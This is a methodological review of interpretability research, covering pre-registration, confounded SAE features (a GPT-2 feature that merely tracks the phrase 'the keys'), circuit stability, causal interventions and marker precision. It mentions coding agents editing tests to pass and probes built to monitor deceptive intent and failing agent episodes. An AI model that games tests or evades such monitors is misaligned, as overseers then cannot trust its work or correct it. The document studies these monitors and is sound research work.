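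Sion then generated two sets of 4,800 worlds (300 families of 16 variants in each set) and sealed one set. The main score used pairs of worlds in which the unchosen branch differed but the best action was the same. A pair counted as correct only if the probe picked the right state out of six in both worlds, which random guessing would achieve in 1/36, or 2.8%, of pairs. To pass, the probe had to beat four baselines, with every 95% interval for the difference above zero. Fewer than 180 usable pairs or 100 families would have made the result insufficient.

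On the development set, the probe scored 0.030, while a baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.156. Sion kept the pass mark anyway and opened the sealed set once. On 293 pairs from 200 families, the probe scored 0.020 and the baseline 0.195. The 95% interval for the difference (probe minus baseline) ran from −0.220 to −0.129. The probe beat only one of the four baselines, and that one scored zero. The development results had made this outcome likely, but the sealed run cost only 75 cents of cloud computing.

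Sion returned to the development set to find out why the probe had failed and tried many other probes, so all these results are exploratory. The original probe couldn't even identify labels printed in the prompt for the chosen action, so its failure revealed little about the unchosen action. A better probe, which also used activations recorded as the model read each label, identified the unchosen state in both worlds for 69% of pairs. But there were only two possible states at that step, so a probe that recognised the chosen state could identify the other by elimination. A control that worked by elimination scored 82%. Sion had already prepared a plan for a new sealed test but suspended it. The test might well have succeeded, but more data could not have shown whether the probe detected the unchosen state directly or by elimination.

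In the repaired design, the unchosen branch splits into a path to a reward and a dead end, which swap places between the two worlds of a pair. The choice and the activations at the labels are the same in both worlds, so a probe that relies only on them must give the same answer in both and be right in only one.

This design also needed a new threshold. The draft rule counted a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, with a chance level of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Sion simulated a probe whose answers carry no information about the correct path but are always opposite in the two worlds. Both answers are right half the time and wrong the other half, so its success rate is 0.50. Under the draft rule, this probe was significant in every simulation. Before collecting any data, Sion switched to accuracy per world, with a chance level of 0.50, and a permutation test that kept families together.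 In 5,000 simulated datasets of each kind, the new rule gave false positives 2.5% of the time for independent answers and 2.2% for opposite ones, as intended.

In the first batch, the probe's accuracy on the unchosen path was 47.9%. But it identified a simple label tied to the chosen action only 40% of the time, below the 80% the plan required, so Sion called the result inconclusive. With more training data, the probe reached 89% on this check and 76% for the path on the chosen branch. Its accuracy on the unchosen path was 52.1% across 141 families (p = 0.18). The families were new to the probe, but there was no sealed test, so this result remains exploratory.

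Sion decided against a sealed test because 600 families would have given a power of only about 0.35 if the true accuracy was near 0.52. That was a good reason not to run a test of that size, but by the usual scaling, about 1,900 families would have given 80% power, and the whole project had cost about four dollars in computing. A better reason to stop is that an accuracy of 0.52 would hardly matter even if it were real.

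### Labelling each analysis by its status

Few studies are entirely confirmatory, so readers need to know which parts are. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asks whether a model computed a number that a probe can read from its activations or copied it from the question. The paper's appendix lists every analysis with its outcome and a status label.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
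|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Thresholds and verdicts frozen before the run | First study of an unwritten sum: unclear, at 0.118 against a pass mark of 0.15 |
| Pre-registered, pass mark set after an earlier study | Frozen, but informed by a near miss | Second study: passed a mark of 0.025, but not the earlier 0.15 |
| Post hoc, rule before running | A later idea, with the reading rule written before its result | Comparison with 31 combinations of the inputs: weakened the claim |
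| Exploratory | Rule in the code before the data, but no frozen plan | First detection of copied digits |
| Pilot | A trial run to choose a design, with no decision rule | Trial run to find where the model uses a country's name |

The second row shows why the word "pre-registered" isn't enough. Both studies had frozen plans, but the second had a much easier pass mark. Without the label, a reader could mistake its result for a straightforward success.

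Shalev Merin also had to replace a test that was supposed to detect a computed value by checking whether the readable value changed when a problem switched from plus to minus. The test missed the computed value in a control where the model was about to write it. Exploratory analysis showed that a probe could read almost any function of the two numbers with near-perfect accuracy, so there was no room for a difference to show. The new version compared shares of variance instead. Shalev Merin set its pass mark on 420 simulated datasets without a computed value, froze it, and judged the test only on new controls. It passed in two models and gave no false positives in 420 further simulations, though one appeared later in 270 simulations of another kind. One planned control was unusable because the model solved only 78% of the problems, below the required 80%. As the appendix also reports, Shalev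 Merin chose its replacement after seeing the other results.

### A prediction that came out reversed

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) tested a prediction about geometry, not behaviour, in the small model Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy measures how much a set of directions twists when it is carried around a small loop. Richards predicted more twisting in planes spanned by two active SAE features than in those spanned by one active and one inactive feature.

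The plan defined a material effect as one of at least 25%, or 0.223 on the logarithmic scale, and set the sample size to give 90% power at that threshold. The prediction would be corroborated if the whole 95% interval lay above the threshold, falsified if it lay below, inconclusive if it straddled it, and undefined if the planes could not be compared fairly. Richards revised the plan once before collecting the data, because the variance used to calculate the sample size came from the wrong point in the model. The correction used only text passages reserved for pilots.

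Across 390 passages, the difference was −0.294, with a 95% interval from −0.440 to −0.149. The planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy, so the prediction was falsified. Fixing the predicted sign in advance mattered, because it would have been easy to argue afterwards that meaningful directions ought to be smoother. But the verdict rule had no category for a reversal. The interval shows that the difference is negative, but not that the reduction is at least 25%, since it includes values closer to zero than −0.223. Richards calls the reduction "material", which goes slightly beyond the data.

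A planned check on whether the measured points were typical of the model's activations could not run as specified, because 390 passages are too few to give a stable estimate of how 2,304 dimensions vary together. Richards used a weaker measure instead and reported the change. The numbers in the plan were enough to show the problem, so a trial run on simulated data would have revealed it.

### Objections to pre-registration

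A pre-registered plan can allow for dated amendments, and researchers can do exploratory work alongside it. Both help to meet the fair criticism that plans are rigid and that researchers often learn how to do a study properly only while doing it. For example, it would have been bad to be stuck with Sion's draft threshold or Shalev Merin's first test. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models of fluids, amended its first plan seven minutes after freezing it, when it had done two short trial runs but no evaluation. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) is stricter. Its software blocks an experiment from starting if anyone has altered the frozen plan, and a separate file records departures from the plan, with entries that can be added but not deleted. When one of its 15 planned runs kept failing, the researchers wrote down that the fifth attempt would be the last,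 and then reported the result as missing.

Departures from a plan can also be accidental. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) left out the Holm correction that its plan required. An earlier revision had applied the correction to the wrong family of tests, a set of 16 that omitted one of the registered hypotheses. Correcting over the registered family changed no verdicts, but without the plan nobody could have known which family to correct.

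A more serious worry is that researchers can write the plan after seeing the results. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a published hash, a short code calculated from the file, which lets readers check that a copy is unaltered. But the date of the freeze is recorded only in a private repository, as the researchers acknowledge, so readers have to trust it. A deposit with an independent archive is better evidence of the date. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) used one. Its plan said that nobody would evaluate any of the 60 trained systems until all had finished, but the software evaluated each as it finished, so the researchers saw outcomes before they corrected a number in the files and issued the verdict. They report that they did not change the scientific plan in response to the outcomes, but they admit that the intended protection failed.

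Even a plan's accurate date doesn't reveal re-runs that a researcher kept private. Vaccaro points out that running another version of an experiment with AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies, and that the unused versions don't appear in the paper. If someone privately repeats the 69-job test of a useless feature ten times, the chance of at least one apparent confirmation is about 22%. The researcher could then file a plan and present the successful batch as new.

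Vaccaro responds that researchers should have to disclose how many prompts and models they tried. This helps when honest researchers would otherwise forget to do so or think it irrelevant. A public list of every registered prediction also helps. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) marks each of its predictions as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also registered seven outcomes that would count against its claims, and reports that two of them occurred. But such a list can't include tests that nobody registered. Similarly, locks such as the seal on the test data mainly protect researchers from their own mistakes, and Sion notes that the seal would not stop an administrator.

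Stronger protection requires something outside the researcher's control. The plan could use a public random number to select the jobs and set the random seeds. If that number appears only after the researcher deposits the plan, the researcher could not pick a lucky batch in advance. Or another team could generate and label the new runs. For the coding agent, that team would need only the plan, the feature's number and 69 new repair jobs.

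## What a significant marker still does not show

If another team ran the 69 new repair jobs and confirmed that the "taking shortcuts" feature predicts test editing, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the feature might still be responding only to the subject of the jobs, such as databases, and every re-run on jobs from the same source would then confirm the result. Holm's correction and pre-registration don't protect against this, because they deal only with chance and selection.

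### A feature that responded to "the keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes a real case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers generated 300 prompts from lists of names, objects and places, and the model failed on 61 of them. They compared the failures with the successes on each of 24,576 SAE features from one layer. After Holm's correction, 146 features were significant.

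The strongest marker had an effect size of 2.93, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its public label was "cryptographic keys", and the researchers first explained the failures as an encryption concept interfering with the model's choice of name.

But "the keys" was also one of the eight objects in the prompts. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same split. Searching the prompts for "the keys" would predict failure with an AUC of (42/61 + 236/239) / 2 = 0.838, while the feature reached 0.839 in cross-validation.

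To test whether the feature caused the failures, the researchers subtracted its contribution at every token and ran the 45 prompts again. Under the simplest causal explanation, accuracy should have risen from 6.7% towards the 92.5% measured on the other prompts. Instead it fell to 4.4%, from three right answers to two. A change of one answer means little, but there was no large improvement.

The SAE features also didn't improve prediction. A classifier using the 100 features with the largest effect sizes had an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.929 for one using the layer's 768 raw activations. Even the 0.927 may be slightly too high, because the researchers describe a fixed set of features and don't mention re-ranking them in each round of cross-validation. A classifier using all 24,576 features, which needs no selection, reached 0.933.

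The researchers generated prompts with five random seeds, including the original one. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but the original feature ranked first only in the original batch. The features that ranked first in the other four batches were also strong in the original, where they ranked second, third and fifth with effect sizes of at least 2.78. Several features probably respond to the same phrase, and small differences between batches determine which one ranks first.

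Without the keys prompts, only five features were significant. Part of this drop comes from lower power, since only 19 of the 61 failures remained. By the researchers' method, a feature's t statistic has to exceed about 5.3 to pass Holm's first step with 61 failures, and about 6.9 with 19. But lower power doesn't explain why the largest effect size fell from 2.93 to about 1.40.

### Five further questions

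The keys prompts are an example of a confound, something related to both the marker and the behaviour that can make them appear directly connected. Checking for confounds is one of five tests that a significant marker still needs.

| Question | Test | Cost in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Do the prompts explain the result? | Compare only prompts of the same kind, or write prompts that separate the suspected confound from the behaviour. | The first needs no new runs but leaves fewer cases. The second needs a new batch. |
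| Does the marker predict new runs? | Freeze the marker and the classifier, then score fresh runs. | A new batch, such as 69 repair jobs for an AUC of 0.70. |
| Does it add to the prompt and visible output? | Compare predictions with and without the marker on the same runs. | Possibly more than a thousand runs if the gain is small. |
| Would the same search find it again? | Repeat the whole search on resampled data or new batches. | None for resampling, a full batch for each other repeat. |
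| Does changing it change the behaviour? | Remove or strengthen it, and make a control change of the same size. | About 82 runs per condition to detect a fall in test editing from 40% to 20% with 80% power. |

### Confounds in the prompts

A high AUC can fall considerably when only prompts of the same kind are compared. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote physics problems in four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. They call a problem "sensitive" if changing the detail clearly lowers the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns to the correct answer. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted this label with an AUC of 0.820 on 15 new problems, but the AUC within each type of irrelevant detail was 0.667 to 0.688.

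Ten of the 15 problems stated a quantity in different units, and all five earlier problems of that type had been sensitive. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the type. But the comparisons within types use only five and ten problems, so they are very imprecise.

A researcher who suspects a confound can write prompts in which it is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that use a model's activations to identify which capabilities a request calls for. On the main test, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was completely right on 94% of requests, and three classifiers that saw only the text were right on 83% to 86%. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, the probe fell to 60% and the text classifiers fell to between 36% and 39%. This suggests that the probe relied partly, but not only, on wording or something that usually goes with it.

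Neither method helps with a confound that nobody has thought of. Comparing runs of the same prompt, as Kirin did, is safer, but it works only for prompts that sometimes produce the behaviour and sometimes don't.

### Which runs to hold out

In the GPT-2 study, cross-validation could not reveal the problem, because the training and test parts both contained prompts with "the keys". Holding out one object at a time would have been more informative, because a classifier trained without "the keys" would have had to predict those 45 failures from something else.

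Held-out runs should therefore differ from the training runs in whatever way the claim is supposed to cover. They also must not influence the choice of marker. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when models should act or abstain, met the second requirement by choosing each probe's layer using only the training data.

### What the marker adds to simpler signals

A marker can predict new runs and still be unnecessary, because a simpler signal may predict them about as well. A fair comparison trains both predictors on the same labels and tests them on the same runs. In Mishra and colleagues' main result, over 135 problems, their probe had an AUC of 0.760, well above the 0.651 of a classifier that used only the prompt's words. But a classifier trained on the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.033 included zero, so Mishra and colleagues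 describe the two as on a par.

The study was too small to settle whether the probe is slightly better. Detecting an AUC difference of 0.033 with 80% power would take about 1,700 problems, by a rough calculation that assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimated AUCs.

Whether a probe predicts better than the prompt alone can also depend on the behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared each probe with the best of four prompt-only classifiers. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test parts. The gain was larger for distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, at 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Even a useless probe would show a small gain on average, because the researcher picked the best of 29 layers but only the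 best of four baselines.

The result also depends on when the marker is read. In *Why2Speak*, probes were only modestly better than a text classifier before the model began to reason, but much better afterwards. A fair test of the later probes would also give the text classifier the written reasoning.

### Confidence inside and outside the model

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compared an internal marker with several behavioural signals. They put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B and had it state its confidence in each answer. They then showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. The marker was a probe's score at the line break directly after the first answer, before the request to check it.

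The baseline combined the probability of the answer's tokens with the model's stated confidence. Depending on the target, it also included either whether the first answer was correct or how strongly the model had endorsed that answer.

| What the probe predicts | Cases | Baseline AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model calls its answer correct | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
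| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two gains are large, but they concern a verdict that anyone can get by asking the model. The last row is more useful in practice, because the behavioural signals didn't help there. About a third of the changed answers were right, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.66 for the 0.614 figure, so the probe has some predictive value but not much. A classifier based on the words and lengths of the question and answer reached 0.585 when predicting whether the second answer was right, although this figure and the probe's 0.614 may not cover the same answers.

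Kumaran and colleagues also tried their probes on a second task, judging how two sentences relate logically. A probe trained on this task predicted successful corrections with an AUC of 0.862. The trivia probe reached only 0.547 on the new task, and the new probe reached 0.477 on trivia. Both tasks therefore contain a predictive signal, but a single probe can't detect it in both.

### Would the same search find it again?

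The GPT-2 features changed places from batch to batch. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this kind of instability for circuits like those in Mahale's study. They resampled the prompts 100 times, repeated the search each time, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

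The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. GPT-2 small had an index of 0.67 on the name-completion task and 1.00 on a grammar task, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had 0.33 on a task about comparing years. Circuits from newly generated datasets were more alike, averaging 0.790, and so were circuits from paraphrased prompts, at 0.799.

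Changing the method could affect the circuit more than changing the data. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year task, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose index against the median circuit was 0.086.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their summary, only GPT-2 small on grammar passes. The threshold may be too strict for very small circuits. Some had only three to twelve connections, so replacing one changes the index a lot. A resample contains on average only about 63% of the distinct prompts, which may be one reason the new datasets gave more stable results.

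A stable circuit can also be inaccurate. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the grammar task, the index was fairly high at 0.69, but the circuits alone gave a different answer from the full model on an average of 75% of inputs.

A researcher can do the same resampling check on saved activations, without new runs. How much the top ten features overlap across resamples is a better measure than how often the same feature comes first, because near-duplicate features can swap ranks. However, resampling would not have exposed the problem with "the keys", since nearly every resample would have contained many of those prompts.

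### Changing the marker

A feature can contribute to a behaviour even if removing it has no effect on that behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant persona, avoids removing single features because other features may carry the same information. The GPT-2 study had at least ten features with similar effect sizes, so when one was removed, the others may have compensated. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that the relevant computation may happen in an earlier layer.

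Kumaran and colleagues' experiments show that removal can be misleading. They measured how well the model's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where zero means no separation. Replacing the activations at the line break with an average had almost no effect. But scrambling the answer reduced the score from 1.17 to 0.09, and then restoring the original activations at the line break alone raised it to 0.89. The last token of the answer apparently carries much of the same information. Replacing the activations at both positions at one middle layer reduced the score to 0.31, compared with 0.82 when they replaced only those at the answer token.

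A probe could also read information at two later positions, but restoring those positions didn't help. Even the successful experiment restored all 5,376 numbers at the line break, not just the combination the probe uses, so it is good evidence that this position matters but weaker evidence about the probe's score.

Adding a feature avoids the problem of duplicates, but a strong push can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. The push can also change less than it seems to. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations in a "refusal" direction could make every answer begin like a refusal, but only about a third became actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without pushing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate. The direction seems to control how the answer begins rather than a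 decision to refuse.

Comparing an intervention with random changes of the same size helps to rule out general damage to the model. On 20 strongly sensitive physics problems, Mishra and colleagues switched off four attention heads, components that move information between tokens. This removed the drop in the correct answer's probability and often reversed it, while the random changes removed about 2% of the drop. But the heads were in layer 16 and the main probe read layer 18, so the experiment supports a role for the heads, not for the probe's direction.

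A causal effect doesn't confirm a feature's label either. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing 16 features from a model with a deceptive prompt changed 86 of 800 answers from "true" to "false" and only four the other way. The features clearly influenced the answers, but removing them did not make the model more honest; its accuracy did not improve from 40%.

### When the behaviour is rare

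A marker's AUC doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, but its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does. Suppose a marker has an AUC of 0.90 and its values are normally distributed with equal spread in runs with and without the behaviour. A threshold that catches 80% of the runs with the behaviour will also flag 16.6% of the runs without it.

If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, 10,000 runs contain 100 cases. The marker catches 80 of them and raises about 1,640 false alarms, so precision is

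80 / (80 + 1,640) ≈ 4.7%

About one alarm in 21 is correct. With the same marker and threshold, precision would be 83% if half the runs showed the behaviour. When the behaviour is rare, a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of ordinary runs would raise precision to about 23%, but would catch only 30 of the 100 cases.

Small studies also can't measure the false alarm rate precisely. Even if a threshold flagged none of the six ordinary runs in the ten repair jobs, the true rate could still be as high as 39% (one-sided 95% upper limit). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 ordinary runs with no false alarms.

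### Monitoring with a correlate

Researchers who want to use a marker for monitoring can reply that it doesn't need to cause the behaviour, just as a barometer helps to forecast storms without causing them. In the example above, a precision of 4.7% would be too low to justify stopping agents automatically, but a reviewer could find 80% of the cases by reading 17% of the transcripts.

Some studies support this reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses a probe to stop agent episodes that are likely to fail. On an online shopping task with Qwen3-1.7B, the probe saved 41.6%, while a monitor that used only visible behaviour saved 9.9% at the same recall target. Adding the visible signals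 to the probe gave no improvement.

A monitor that makes no causal claim still has to predict new runs and do better than simpler signals. The GPT-2 feature fails the second requirement because a word search is easier to run. A correlate can also stop working when the prompts change. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes became much less accurate after the prompt's wording was shortened. In a workload that never mentions keys, the GPT-2 feature would almost never be active, so the monitor would miss nearly every failure.

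Whether a marker causes the behaviour matters when someone wants to change the behaviour rather than detect it. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) removed 300 features one at a time, chosen partly because they correlated with whether answers were right. On average, each removal changed the model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by about 0.01 percentage points. Steering the model with the 50 to 300 most promising features together didn't improve its accuracy and often reduced it.
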